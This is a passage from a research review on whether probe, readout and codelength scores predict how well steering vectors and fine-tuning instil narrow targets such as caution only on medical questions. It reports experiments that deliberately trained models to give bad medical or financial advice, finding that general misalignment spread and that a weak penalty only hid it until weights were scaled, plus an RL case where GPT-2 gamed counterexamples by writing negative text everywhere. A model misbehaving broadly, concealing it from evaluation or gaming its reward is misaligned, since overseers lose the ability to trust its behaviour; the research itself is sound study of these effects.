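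Steering vectors and probes need different translations from model A to model B. A steering vector is a shift in the hidden state, so translating it means multiplying it by the map from A to B. A probe scores a hidden state, so using A's probe in B means mapping B's hidden states into A's space and scoring them there. This amounts to multiplying the probe by the transpose of the map from B to A.

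Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own (native) probe. For example, if the native probe has an AUROC of 0.96, a transferred probe that keeps 85 percent of the excess over 0.5 scores 0.89. Transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93 percent of the native steering effect. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model pair and concept, this was a smaller share than the corresponding probe kept.

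The results seem to support the hypothesis more for recognising a concept than for controlling it, but the evidence is modest, since nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the study's preset thresholds. Native probes had a near-perfect AUROC, which makes small losses look even smaller. On the d′ scale, which has no ceiling, transferred probes kept 65 to 79 percent of native performance and beat steering in nine cases. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than the neutral ones, so translation errors may explain some of the lost steering effect.

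### Predicting which concepts will steer

Comparing the rankings requires a reading score and a steering score for each of many concepts. Billa (2026) obtained both for 24 concepts in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*. The reading score uses the model's output matrix, which normally converts the final layer's hidden state into a score for every token. Billa also applied this matrix to hidden states at earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, and counted how often the correct answer ranked first. This readout needs no training, so it can't learn the concept from labels as a probe can.

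For the steering score, Billa picked one answer word, averaged the hidden states of prompts with that answer, and subtracted the average for the other prompts. Adding this vector to the hidden states of the other prompts should make the chosen word more likely. The score is the largest rise in the word's probability at any layer.

The concepts were pairs such as mammal or bird, metal or wood, and Europe or Asia. Each pair had two single-token answers, about 22 items per answer and the same number of prompt templates. In Gemma-2-2B, applying the output matrix at the best layer gave the right continent for 41 percent of prompts, and steering raised the target's probability by 20 percentage points. For "ancient or modern", both figures were zero. Across the concepts, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

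This result depended on the matched design. Across families of concepts that differed in the number of possible answers, the number of prompts per answer and the prompt format, the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant (p = 0.54). This is a problem for trainers, whose candidate targets are rarely matched in this way. Even A (caution on all questions) and B (caution on medical questions only) differ in form, because only B has a condition.

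Concepts that scored near zero on both measures also account for part of the high correlation. Among concepts with a peak readout above 10 percent, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the two Qwen models and Llama-8B. These subsets contain only 9 to 14 concepts.

Billa's explanation for the correlation is that, if the rest of the model is roughly linear, adding a vector d changes the token scores by about the output matrix times d. Steering towards a word then works when d points towards that word's vector in the output matrix, and a good readout shows that the model represents the concept this way. This makes the result less surprising, because the predictor and the outcome both depend on the score of a particular word. It is uncertain whether the readout would predict how well a model can be steered towards caution, which it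 can express in hundreds of different words.

Another possible explanation is that both scores reflect whether the model can do the task at all. On five more varied tasks in Gemma-2-2B, the readout found the right answer for 47 to 95 percent of the prompts the model answered correctly, but for at most 17 percent of those the model got wrong.

Billa's concepts of even and odd are one exception, and they are relevant to C, caution on questions with an even number of words. The output matrix gave the right answer for about 27 percent of these prompts, more than for most other concepts, yet steering raised the target's probability by less than 1 percentage point. More than 13,000 tokens in the output matrix aligned with the steering vector better than "odd" did.

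### What trained probes predicted

Billa also trained logistic-regression probes on the five more varied tasks. They were more than 93 percent accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including early layers where steering had no effect. Choosing the layer where the probe was most accurate often gave a poor steering layer. The table shows the rise in the target word's probability, in percentage points, for the three tasks with enough data:

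| Task | Best possible layer | Layer chosen by output matrix | Layer chosen by trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a sequence | 35.0 | 35.0 | 0.4 |
| Arithmetic | 13.0 | 13.0 | 11.3 |
| Geography | 8.4 | 8.4 | 3.4 |

The figures for the output matrix exclude the last layer, where the readout behaves oddly. Billa attributes the probes' poor selections to the hidden state's 2,304 dimensions, which are enough for logistic regression to separate almost any two groups.

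This evidence is about layers, but a trainer needs to compare concepts. Billa does not report a correlation between trained-probe accuracy and steering over the 24 matched concepts. Final accuracy would probably predict steering poorly there too, because the scores are all above 93 percent and differ little between concepts. Codelength might separate the concepts better.

Some simple readouts predict how well steering works without using the output matrix. Braun found that steering is more reliable for behaviours whose hidden states separate well along the mean difference. Billa found a similar pattern across layers in a small test of refusal in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where how well the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts had a correlation of 0.945 with how well steering worked. Both readouts used the same direction as the steering. A trained probe can use any direction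 that separates the classes, so its accuracy may be weak evidence about the steering direction.

### When steering works and the readout fails

Nadaf expected the output matrix to fail wherever steering fails, but found many cases where steering worked and the output matrix failed. The steering vectors were function vectors, which make a model perform a task. To make one for antonyms, Nadaf averaged the hidden states for 15 prompts that each contained five worked examples, then subtracted the average for the same 15 questions without examples. Adding the resulting vector to the model's hidden state on a question without examples should have the same effect as showing the examples.

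Nadaf tested 12 tasks, such as naming capitals and forming plurals, on base and instruction-tuned versions of three models, for 72 combinations of task and model. A method counted as successful if it worked more than 10 percent of the time. Steering worked when it produced the right answer, and reading worked when the right token was among the output matrix's top ten. Both methods succeeded in 58 combinations, only steering in ten, only reading in three, and neither in one.

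The largest gap was for naming the first letter of a word. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, steering was 96 percent accurate with the best of eight prompt formats and 78 percent accurate on average across all eight, but the readout never found the letter for more than 5 percent of words.

Such gaps probably arise mainly because Nadaf read the hidden states of bare prompts, before any steering. The base Llama model named the capital correctly for only 8 percent of bare prompts, compared with 84 percent of prompts with five examples. A readout of 5.6 percent on the bare prompts is therefore consistent with a model that isn't yet doing the task. The function vector adds the missing instruction, and later layers work out the answer. This also explains why the vector for capitals worked best at around the sixth of 32 layers on average, while answers usually became readable only in the last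 third of a model.

The scoring exaggerates some gaps as well. For first letters, a steered answer counted as correct if the letter appeared anywhere in up to three tokens of output, while the readout counted only if it gave the correct first token. In the base Llama model, readout accuracy on this task peaked at 3.5 percent even after steering, while steering accuracy averaged 36 percent. At the last layer, the readout is the model's prediction of its next token. If Nadaf's measurement included that layer, most of the steering successes must have come from later tokens or loose matches.

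Nadaf then checked whether a more powerful probe could find the missing answers. A network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units recovered them in five of the ten cases, as judged by Hewitt and Liang's comparison with shuffled labels. In the base Llama model, it found the right capital for 40 percent of countries as early as the second layer, compared with 13 percent for the control. In these cases, the information was present in a form that the output matrix did not decode.

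The other five cases are weak evidence that a model can steer towards something it doesn't represent. Three of them concern the colours of objects. There are only about eight possible colours, so a probe can put nearly all of them in its top ten without using the input, and both the real and the control probes scored above 80 percent. The probe also scored zero on plurals in both Gemma models, although the information was clearly available, since the output matrix found the right plural for 80 to 90 percent of words. This is probably because Nadaf tested the probe on words whose plurals had never appeared among its training labels.

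In Nadaf's detailed results, the readout sometimes beat steering, although Nadaf writes that steering always matched or beat the readout. For English-to-Spanish translation in the base Mistral model, the readout scored 100 percent and steering scored at most 92 percent.

More importantly for naturalness, the tasks rank in a similar order on the two scores. The rank correlation between average steering accuracy and the best readout, calculated from Nadaf's published figures for 11 tasks, is between 0.62 and 0.84 in the six models. This leaves out the task of reversing a sentence's sentiment, which used a different readout. So even when the absolute scores are far apart, the tasks that are easy by one score tend to be easy by the other. Existing ability may also explain this agreement, since Nadaf found correlations of 0.73 to 0.87 between steering accuracy and the unmodified model's accuracy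 on bare prompts.

### When a probe succeeds and steering fails

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) reports the opposite failure. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered medical exam questions ten times each. If at least six of the answers to a question were right, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking", because the model usually answered correctly but had reasoned its way to a wrong answer. A majority vote over ten attempts raised accuracy on the 1,273 test questions by 7.4 points, so better control could have corrected some errors.

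A probe on the last token of a finished answer could tell overthinking from other errors with 71.6 percent accuracy. Always guessing the more common kind of error would score 66.7 percent, so the signal is real but weak. Telling overthinking errors from correct answers was easier, at 81.5 percent. Yet none of 29 fixed linear steering set-ups reliably improved the model's accuracy, including those using mean differences, probe weights, several layers at once and subspaces of up to five dimensions. Steering along the general difference between correct and incorrect answers lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. The same code successfully steered refusal, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation.

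Timing explains some of the failure. A probe for overthinking, applied at the end of the question before the model began to answer, was only 54.4 percent accurate, where chance was 50. Most of the signal appeared as the model wrote its answer, so the model had often already made an error by the time the probe could detect it. By contrast, the model can represent a condition such as "this is a medical question" before answering.

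The overthinking direction also overlaps heavily with the general direction for correctness. Removing it from the hidden states lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference on average. Liu suggests that the model uses the same direction for its medical reasoning, so a push strong enough to affect the errors also disturbs correct answers. A fixed vector was too crude, but some control was possible. A small network trained to adapt its edit to each hidden state raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and making 104 correct ones wrong.

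The output matrix would have given a better warning than the trained probe. When Liu used Billa's method to distinguish overthinking from correct answers, it was only 58.6 percent accurate, compared with 81.5 percent for the probe.

### Which conflicts remain

The layers where steering works differ between studies, mostly because the studies used different kinds of vectors. Billa found that steering failed in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and succeeded near the end, Nadaf's function vectors worked best in early layers, and Sadeghi and Becker steered truthfulness and sentiment successfully just before the middle. Billa's vectors point to a particular answer word, so they work where the model is about to choose a word. Function vectors set a task that later layers must carry out, so they work better early. Caution is more like sentiment or refusal than like a particular answer word such as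 "France", so a low score from the output matrix in the middle layers would be a poor reason to reject it as a target.

Liu found a disagreement between probing and steering that is harder to explain away. A probe distinguished overthinking from correct answers fairly well, and the model could usually answer the questions, but steering failed at every layer and strength tested. A trainer who had ranked this target by probe accuracy would have been too optimistic. The two methods conflict less on the distinction between overthinking and other errors, which was hard both to detect with a probe and to steer.

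Steering also affects hidden states differently across models. After steering, applying the output matrix to Mistral's hidden states often gave the right answer, while in Llama and Gemma steering barely improved this readout on the tasks where it had failed before. Nadaf suggests that function vectors write the answer into Mistral's hidden states but redirect the computation in the other two. If so, the same readout could predict how well steering works better in one family of models than in another.

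For conditional targets such as B and C, probing and steering can seem to conflict just because the probe scores the condition and the usual steering vector scores the caution. C could do badly on probing and well on steering without any contradiction.

A fairer comparison would read and steer the condition itself. An experimenter could instruct a model to be cautious only on medical questions, ask it how to mend a bicycle, and add the direction for "medical" to its hidden states. If the answer becomes cautious, the model can use that direction as a condition for its behaviour. The same test for C would add a direction for "even" to a question with an odd number of words. Running this test on a few dozen conditions, and measuring a codelength for each, would show whether the conditions that are easy to read can also control what a model does.

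## What a target's rivals do to its score

All the measures so far score a target by itself. But fine-tuning selects among every rule that fits the training data, so a model may not learn an easy target such as B (caution on medical questions only) because a rival such as A (caution on all questions) is even easier to learn. If this is common, a target's naturalness depends on its rivals, and a score for the target alone will often mislead the trainer.

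### Twenty pairs of target and rival

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) ran the founding test in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, starting from a puzzle about BERT. Probes could read who did what to whom from its hidden states with over 90 percent accuracy. Yet after fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences contain the same words. In the training data, inferring implication from word overlap gave the right answer for 90 percent of the examples where it applied.

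Lovering and colleagues proposed that two quantities determine which rule a model adopts. One is the amount of evidence against the rival in the training data. The other is relative extractability:

relative extractability = codelength of the rival / codelength of the target

A value above 1 means that the target is easier to extract than the rival.

They tested this by training a model to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The targets were three rules of English grammar, such as subject-verb agreement, and the rivals were surface cues, such as the sentence's length or first word. Variants of these gave 20 target-rival pairs. Each training set began with 2,000 sentences, half of them grammatical with the cue and half ungrammatical without it, so the target and the rival both fit the labels perfectly. The researchers then added counterexamples (ungrammatical sentences with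 the cue) at shares from 0.1 to 50 percent. For each pair, they recorded the smallest share at which the fine-tuned model was almost perfect (an F-score above 0.99).

The table gives the rank correlation of that share with each codelength and with their ratio:

| Model | Target's codelength | Rival's codelength | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.44 | −0.71 | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | −0.73 | −0.74 |
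| T5 | 0.48 | −0.27 | −0.67 |
| GPT-2 | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.50 |

Models needed fewer counterexamples when the target was easier relative to its rival, and often needed none when the target was the easier of the two. BERT and T5 could learn every target almost perfectly when no rival was available, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the differences.

The target's own codelength was a poor predictor, but the rival's was nearly as good as the ratio for RoBERTa and GPT-2, and not far behind for BERT. The ratio was clearly better only for T5. A second measure of extractability, the area under the loss curve, gave similar results. The ratio and the rival's score predicted it about equally well for BERT (−0.64 and −0.62), but the ratio did much better for T5 (−0.81 and −0.53).

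The choice of pairs may explain much of this. In BERT, the targets' codelengths ranged from 93 to 443 bits and the rivals' from 12 to 3,421, so most of the variation in the ratio came from the rivals. (The longest codes exceed the number of labels because classifiers trained on the first small blocks overfitted.) Three of the pairs show the pattern well. All use the agreement rule in complex sentences, and the target's codelength is nearly constant:

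| Rival cue | Target | Rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence begins with certain words | 181 bits | 12 bits | 0.07 |
| Sentence is longer | 183 bits | 94 bits | 0.51 |
| Noun before the verb is singular | 192 bits | 168 bits | 0.88 |

A score for the target alone would treat these three cases as the same.

In an experiment on sequences of numbers, Lovering and colleagues kept the rival fixed and varied the target. The rival was "the sequence contains a 2", with a codelength of about 400 bits. A small recurrent network learned the target "contains a 1" (290 bits) when only 0.1 percent of the training examples were counterexamples. It failed to learn "the first number equals the last" (about 398,000 bits) even when counterexamples made up a large share. Since the rival was the same, the targets' codelengths explain the different results. The target's own score is therefore still useful,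 especially for comparing targets as far apart as B and C (caution when the question has an even number of words).

Lovering and colleagues let their classifiers change all of the model's weights, which ordinary probes don't do. The codelengths in these correlations therefore measure how fast fine-tuning learns each cue alone, which is closer to sample complexity than to what a frozen model represents. The experiment also didn't vary a feature's extractability to see whether the outcome changed, and Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown causation. With 20 pairs built from three grammatical rules, a correlation of −0.82 is compatible with true values from about −0.6 to −0.9, so the small differences in the first table mean little.

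### Repeats and causal evidence

Nobody seems to have repeated the codelength comparison on a current large model. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) is the one direct repeat, and it used reinforcement learning on GPT-2. The model was rewarded for continuing a film review positively when a target cue was present and for continuing it negatively when the cue was absent. In one task, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10 and the rival was the word "review" in front of the rating. With no counterexamples in training, the reward on prompts where the cues disagreed rose with the target's extractability relative to the rival's.

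Harder targets also needed more counterexamples. The easiest needed none, and three harder ones needed 1, 5 and 50 percent. The hardest involved counting spaces, so it resembles C. When counterexamples for this target were common, the model did well on them by writing negative text for every prompt, even when both cues called for positive text. Testing only on counterexamples would have made this look like success. Results were also mixed on prompts with only the target's cue. Cruz and colleagues discarded runs that never converged to a good policy.

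Image models show a similar bias. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separately varied how well a feature predicts the label and how available it is to the network. Nonlinear networks relied on available features more than an optimal classifier would, and sometimes preferred them to features that predicted the label better.

Teaching a network the target first may not always remove an easier rival's advantage. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) tested whether easier features have this advantage only because networks learn them first. It trained networks on a hard feature until they had mastered it, then added an easy one. The easy feature still accounted for more of the variance in the hidden states, though by a smaller margin. The experiment measured representation, not behaviour.

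Changing pretraining can have a larger effect. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, with examples in the prompt indicating which task applied. One group trained on equal amounts of both tasks throughout. The other began with 90 percent of one task and moved gradually to an equal mix. The researchers then fine-tuned both groups to refuse one task and keep doing the other. Examples of the task to be kept made up 10 percent of the fine-tuning data.

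Here the target is "refuse this task" and the broad rival is "refuse everything". Networks from the equal mix wrongly refused the other task too, mainly early in fine-tuning, while those from the uneven mix rarely did. When Bruijns and colleagues disabled attention in the second layer, networks from the equal mix got much worse at both tasks. Networks from the uneven mix fell to 2 percent accuracy on one task but still scored 99 percent on the other. The hidden states strongly represented which task applied, in linear form, only in networks from the uneven mix.

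This is causal evidence that a narrow target's difficulty depends on the pretrained model, because both groups had the same target and fine-tuning data. It also fits the idea that a narrow target does better when its condition is easy to extract. But the networks in the main experiments had only two layers. The comparison also included only networks that had mastered both tasks, which were all 100 from the uneven mix and 22 of the 100 from the equal mix.

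### Teaching bad advice on one subject only

In 2025, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and their colleagues ran the experiment that most closely matches B and A in a modern chat model. They wanted a model that gave bad medical advice but behaved well otherwise. The target was "misbehave on medical questions", and the rival was "misbehave on all questions", which fits medical examples equally well. Zhang and colleagues cite this group's work for showing that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one.

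After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones. Its fidelity to the narrow target, when measured against the general rival, was therefore only about 60 percent.

Good advice on other subjects has the same role as the counterexamples in Lovering and colleagues' test: it is meant to rule out the rival, here general misbehaviour. When good advice made up 83 percent of the data and bad medical advice the rest, the model still misbehaved in general. General misbehaviour disappeared only when the share of good advice reached about 92 percent, and by then the model had not learned the target either, giving bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time.

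What worked was a penalty on changes elsewhere. The researchers wrote matching examples of good and bad advice in other subjects and trained the model to minimise

L(θ) + λK(θ)

where θ is the adapter or vector, L is the loss on bad medical advice and K is the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the other subjects. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. A smaller λ could be deceptive. The model also seemed to behave well in general, but misbehaved when the researchers scaled up the trained weights. The penalty had only pushed the general behaviour below the level at which it showed.

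The researchers trained the narrow and general solutions as a steering vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter, all at the middle layer of a 48-layer model. Both behaviours fit in a rank-1 adapter, and even in a single vector, so minimal rank can't distinguish them. A trainer relying on rank would have predicted a tie, but the general solution won.

### Efficiency and stability

Two other measures did separate the solutions. Efficiency is how low a loss a solution reaches with an update of a given size, or norm. To measure it, the researchers multiplied the trained weights by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the medical training data at each norm. The general solution usually had its lowest loss at a smaller norm than the narrow one. Its lowest loss was also lower, so the general rival fitted the medical examples better than the narrow target did. The general solution also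 changed the model's predictions about twice as much as the narrow one did, even on medical questions.

Stability is how well a solution survives random noise. The researchers replaced the trained weights x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

where y is random noise at right angles to x. At ε = 0.6, for example, the new weights keep 80 percent of x. The loss rose faster for the narrow solution in all three forms. By this measure C would probably do badly too, because Hahn and Rofin proved that functions like PARITY are fragile under small changes to the weights.

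The efficiency and stability measures overlap. If y has the same length as x, as the formula suggests, a solution with a larger norm also gets more noise. The narrow solutions usually needed a larger norm, so some of their instability may result from their inefficiency. Adding noise of the same absolute size to both solutions would separate the two effects.

When the researchers removed the penalty from the narrow solution and continued training on bad medical advice, both the vector and the adapters drifted back to general misbehaviour. Adding the penalty to a general solution eventually made it narrow, so the objective seems to matter more than the starting point.

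### Whether the penalty explains the result

The narrow solution's higher loss could be a result of how the researchers produced it, which is a serious objection to the efficiency result. If both runs find their minimum, minimising L alone must give a loss at least as low as minimising L + λK. Almost any extra penalty would raise the loss on the training data, even one unrelated to generality.

A defender can reply that the penalty need not raise L. If the model could recognise medical questions perfectly and make its behaviour depend on that, one solution could minimise both terms. On this view, the rise in L measures how hard it is to implement the condition in an adapter of that size.

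Imperfect confidence could explain why the narrow rule has a higher loss. A question about jaw pain might be medical or dental, so a model with the narrow rule has to split its probability between good and bad advice, while a model with the general rule can put all of it on bad advice. The logarithmic loss penalises even rare mistakes heavily. Suppose the narrow model gives the desired answer a probability of 0.98 on 99 questions in 100 and 0.01 on the other, which it fails to recognise as medical. Its average loss is 0.99 × 0.029 + 0.01 × 6.64 = 0.095 bits. A general model that always gives the desired answer a probability of 0.97 has a loss of 0.044 bits. The general model has the lower loss even though it does slightly worse on 99 percent of the questions. If this explanation is right, the narrow model should be least confident on questions that are only marginally medical, which an experimenter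 could check.

The drift back after the penalty is removed is weaker evidence than it looks, because any solution that a penalty holds away from the minimum of L will move once the penalty is gone. Where the model ended up is more informative, since it could have settled on a better narrow solution but moved to a general one instead.

Evidence from training without a penalty is more useful here. The attempts to mix in good advice also failed to produce an effective narrow model. Zhang and colleagues instead trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, including ones that repeatedly raise and lower the rate. No run had clearly better general behaviour at the same or lower training loss. This makes it less likely that a narrow solution is easy to reach, but they acknowledge that all the runs may have ended in the same minimum.

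A few narrow solutions did appear without a penalty, but they were poor. When Soligo, Turner and their colleagues trained repeatedly on very few examples (about 4 for a rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 for rank 32), the model could misbehave on medical questions alone. But it gave bad medical advice much less often, and in some cases every misaligned answer was in Mandarin.

A control experiment could show whether the penalty or the narrow condition raises the narrow solution's loss on medical examples. The experimenter would train a general solution with an equally strong penalty that tied its behaviour outside medicine to that of an already misaligned model. If the general solution's loss on medical examples rose as much as the narrow solution's, the penalty itself would be the cause. If it hardly rose, the narrow condition would be the likely cause.

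### Subtracting the easiest rival

These results suggest correcting a target's score for its competition. For any measure S on which a higher score means a more natural target, the rival-corrected score is

N(T) = S(T) − max S(R)

where the maximum is over all rivals R that fit the training data. With codelength, where shorter is better, this becomes the length of the shortest rival's code minus the length of the target's. A positive score means that the target is easier than every rival. The difference predicted the required share of counterexamples about as well as the ratio did in Lovering and colleagues' data (−0.84 for BERT and −0.74 for T5).

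For targets such as A and B, which both require cautious answers, the difference has an advantage over the ratio because the bits needed to express caution cancel out. If expressing caution takes 500 bits and B's condition takes another 170, B trails A by 170 bits and the ratio is 0.75. If expressing caution took 5,000 bits, B would still trail by 170 bits, but the ratio would be 0.97 and the two would look almost equal.

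To score B, take the codelengths of the conditions alone, with 1,000 labels and the same blocks as in the earlier example. B's condition takes 270 bits and A's, which always holds, about 100. The figures for the other two rivals are invented for illustration:

| Training data | Easiest rival that still fits | Rival | B | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious answers to medical questions that name a drug | A: always be cautious | 100 bits | 270 bits | −170 |
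| The same, plus ordinary answers on other subjects | Be cautious if the question names a drug | 220 bits | 270 bits | −50 |
| The same, plus cautious answers to medical questions that name no drug | Be cautious about people's health but not animals' | 390 bits | 270 bits | +120 |

B's own score is the same in every row, but its corrected score rises because the new data rule out the easier rivals. Naturalness in this sense depends on the training data as well as the target and the model, so a trainer can improve it by choosing better examples.

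The corrected score also roughly estimates how many counterexamples a target needs. In the program-length example, the words "only on medical questions" added about 15 bits to a prompt, so B starts about 15 bits behind A. One ordinary answer about bicycles gives 5.6 bits of evidence for B, so three such answers would be enough for an ideal Bayesian learner to favor B over A.

Hedging changes this calculation. If B fits each medical example about 0.05 bits worse than A does, as in the illustration above, then 1,000 medical examples add 50 bits to A's lead, and collecting more of them would help A further. B now needs 65 / 5.6, or about 12 counterexamples. With 10,000 medical examples, it needs 92. The required number grows with the data set, but the share stays near 1 percent. This is a reason to measure the share, as Lovering and colleagues did.

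Real fine-tuning can need far more than this. In the bad-advice experiment, a share of 83 percent wasn't enough. The corrected score may still rank targets correctly, but it isn't a reliable way to decide how many counterexamples to collect.

Subtracting only the easiest rival can also understate the competition. If a rule L bits long has a prior probability of 2^(−L), a thousand rivals that are each 10 bits longer than the target have almost the same total probability as the target, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Comparing the target with only the easiest of them would still give it a lead of 10 bits. When there are many rivals, it is better to add up their probabilities and compare the total with the target's.

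### Rivals that nobody listed

The main weakness of the corrected score is that someone has to list the rivals. Lovering et al. and Cruz et al. built their data around one known rival at a time, but ordinary training data contain many accidental patterns.

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found several rivals in Tülu 3, a family of open models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters that share the same supervised fine-tuning data. The models learned to leave out their usual introduction to code when a request contained the phrase "Write a Python function". They also learned to answer briefly in Malay and Indonesian, and to use a particular format for mathematics when the question gave a character's backstory. The smallest model learned such patterns most consistently, but all three learned them to a significant degree. A trainer scoring the target "answer coding questions helpfully" would probably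 not have listed the rule about "Write a Python function" as a rival.

Models may actually learn a rule that is neither narrow nor general misbehaviour. Li and colleagues found that harmful answers became rarer as prompts got further from the training data, which fits neither rule exactly. They compared four fine-tuned models with the same base models instructed to be evil. The average correlation between distance and harm was −0.75 after fine-tuning and −0.08 under the instruction, so fine-tuning had not simply made the models evil in general. But the correlations varied a lot between models, and in Olmo-3.1-32B both were about −0.65.

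The format of the examples also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of general misbehaviour fell by an average of 52.5 percent. *An Emergent Mirage* also reports that such effects are highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data. A more realistic rival to narrow bad advice might therefore be "misbehave on requests that resemble these in subject and format". Nobody has measured whether this rival's score is closer to the target's than the general rule's is.

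The mixed-data experiment may also have had an unlisted rival. The added examples covered advice on other subjects, while the test for general misbehaviour used a separate set of general questions. The rule "misbehave unless the question resembles the good-advice examples" fits that mixture but fails the test. The penalty also covered advice on other subjects, yet it produced good behaviour on the general questions, so this rival can't be the whole explanation unless the penalty constrains a model more broadly than examples do.

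Searching for rivals by how quickly a model learns them can miss the ones it learns slowly. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) scores the availability of a shortcut from a network's early predictions. In a test on bird pictures with two shortcuts, the network learned one shortcut faster than the true label and the other more slowly, and the score missed the slower one. A short pilot run could also miss slowly learned rivals.

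A probe may be able to suggest rivals without anyone listing them. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) taught 11 models new relations, each derived from one they already knew by a random one-to-one mapping. The fine-tuned models generalised better when the answers to the original relation had been linearly readable before fine-tuning. Their wrong answers tended to match the probe's wrong answers more than they matched what the pretrained model could recall. For relations of this kind, a trainer could use the probe's errors to choose which wrong rule to test against. A behaviour such as caution has no fixed set of answers for a probe to choose from, so the trainer would first have to decide which conditions to probe for.

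## Whether any measure predicts faithful fine-tuning

Trainers score a target in advance to predict how fine-tuning will turn out, but researchers judge the outcome in different ways. Some measure how well the model performs the training task, others measure how it behaves on other inputs, and a few measure whether the new behaviour lasts. Fidelity depends on the last two, so performance on the training task is weaker evidence of it, though easier to measure.

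These outcomes can even move in opposite directions. In the learning-rate schedule experiment described earlier, Zhang and colleagues used 320 questions from a harmfulness benchmark to score each model trained on risky financial advice. A model's loss on the financial data correlated with its alignment score at 0.84, so the models that learned the advice best tended to behave worst elsewhere. If the trainer had wanted bad advice only on finance, a measure that correctly predicted training loss would have ranked the models in nearly the reverse order of how faithfully they met that goal.

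### Forecasting the score on the training task

Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, tested whether a few probes that need little compute can replace a fine-tuning run. They took five pretrained language models, including RoBERTa and XLNet, and made 20 more by training four of them on scrambled Wikipedia text for 500 to 6,000 steps, which damaged them to different degrees. They probed each model's 12 layers for seven properties of sentences, such as tense and whether the subject is singular, which gave 84 probe accuracies per model. They also fine-tuned every model on six standard classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, and used linear regression to predict the fine-tuned accuracy from the probe accuracies.

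Zhu and colleagues tested the regression with five-fold cross-validation, fitting it to about 20 models and predicting the other five. As a baseline, they ran the same regression on random numbers. With the best three probe accuracies for each task, the prediction error was 42 to 81 percent lower than the baseline's. Fine-tuning on the six tasks took about 30 GPU hours, while probing took 0.7 GPU hours and 1.3 CPU hours.

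The true gain is probably smaller than reported. Zhu and colleagues tried all 95,284 possible sets of three probe accuracies and reported the one with the lowest cross-validated error. With only 25 models, some sets will fit well by luck. A rough calculation suggests that even if all 84 accuracies were noise, the best set would have an error about 40 percent lower than a typical random set. Luck could therefore explain most of the 42 percent reduction in error for judging whether one sentence implies another, and much of the 48 percent reduction for recognising paraphrases. Luck is less likely to explain the results for the other four tasks, where the error fell by 73 to 81 percent.

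The baseline is also weak when the regression has many inputs. In another test, Zhu and colleagues used the 12 accuracies for a single property, one per layer, and cut the error by 38 to 43 percent on average across the six tasks. But the baseline regression, with 12 random inputs and 20 models to learn from, overfits badly. By the standard formula for such a regression, predicting the average score for every model would cut the baseline's error by about 42 percent without any probing. With three inputs, the reduction would be only about 9 percent.

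The cross-validation may also have been too easy, because damaged copies of one model could appear both among the models used to fit the forecast and among those it predicted. Zhu and colleagues checked whether three probe accuracies could identify a model's family. The best set identified the family of only 8 percent of models, while always guessing RoBERTa would have been right for 24 percent. A result that far below guessing suggests a fault in the check, so the forecast might still fail on a new family of models.

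Even a perfect forecast of this kind would rank models for a fixed task, whereas a trainer needs to rank targets for a fixed model. The useful probes also often had little to do with the task. For example, two of the three best predictors of performance at recognising duplicate questions were the accuracies of probes for tense. Such probes seem to indicate a model's general quality, which is the same whether the target is A (caution on all questions), B (caution on medical questions only) or C (caution when the word count is even).

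Computer vision researchers have also scored models without fine-tuning them. One score, LEEP, runs the new task's images through a pretrained classifier and measures how well the classifier's own labels predict the new ones. Another, LogME, calculates the model evidence for the new labels given the pretrained features, much as Immer and colleagues did for probes. Later comparisons found that the best score depended on the setup, including the choice of models and data sets. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* continued this work for language models and, as described earlier, found perplexity insufficient.

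### Forecasting which other questions a behaviour reaches

A trainer who wants B needs to know how the model will answer questions that the training data never covered. Zhang and colleagues' forecast for single questions does this in three steps:

1. Run a test question through the model before fine-tuning, save its hidden state at the last layer, and measure the squared length of that state along each of 150 random directions.
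2. After fine-tuning, have an LLM judge score the model's answers from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless).
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the scores from the 150 numbers, and test it on questions left out of the fit.

They did this for three fine-tuned models, one with 1,414 general questions and two with the 320 harmfulness questions. Predicting the average score for every question gave a typical error of 24 to 27 points. The regression reduced this to between 16 and 21 points, and none of 200 trials with shuffled scores did as well. Hidden states from the base model worked about as well as those from the instruction-tuned model.

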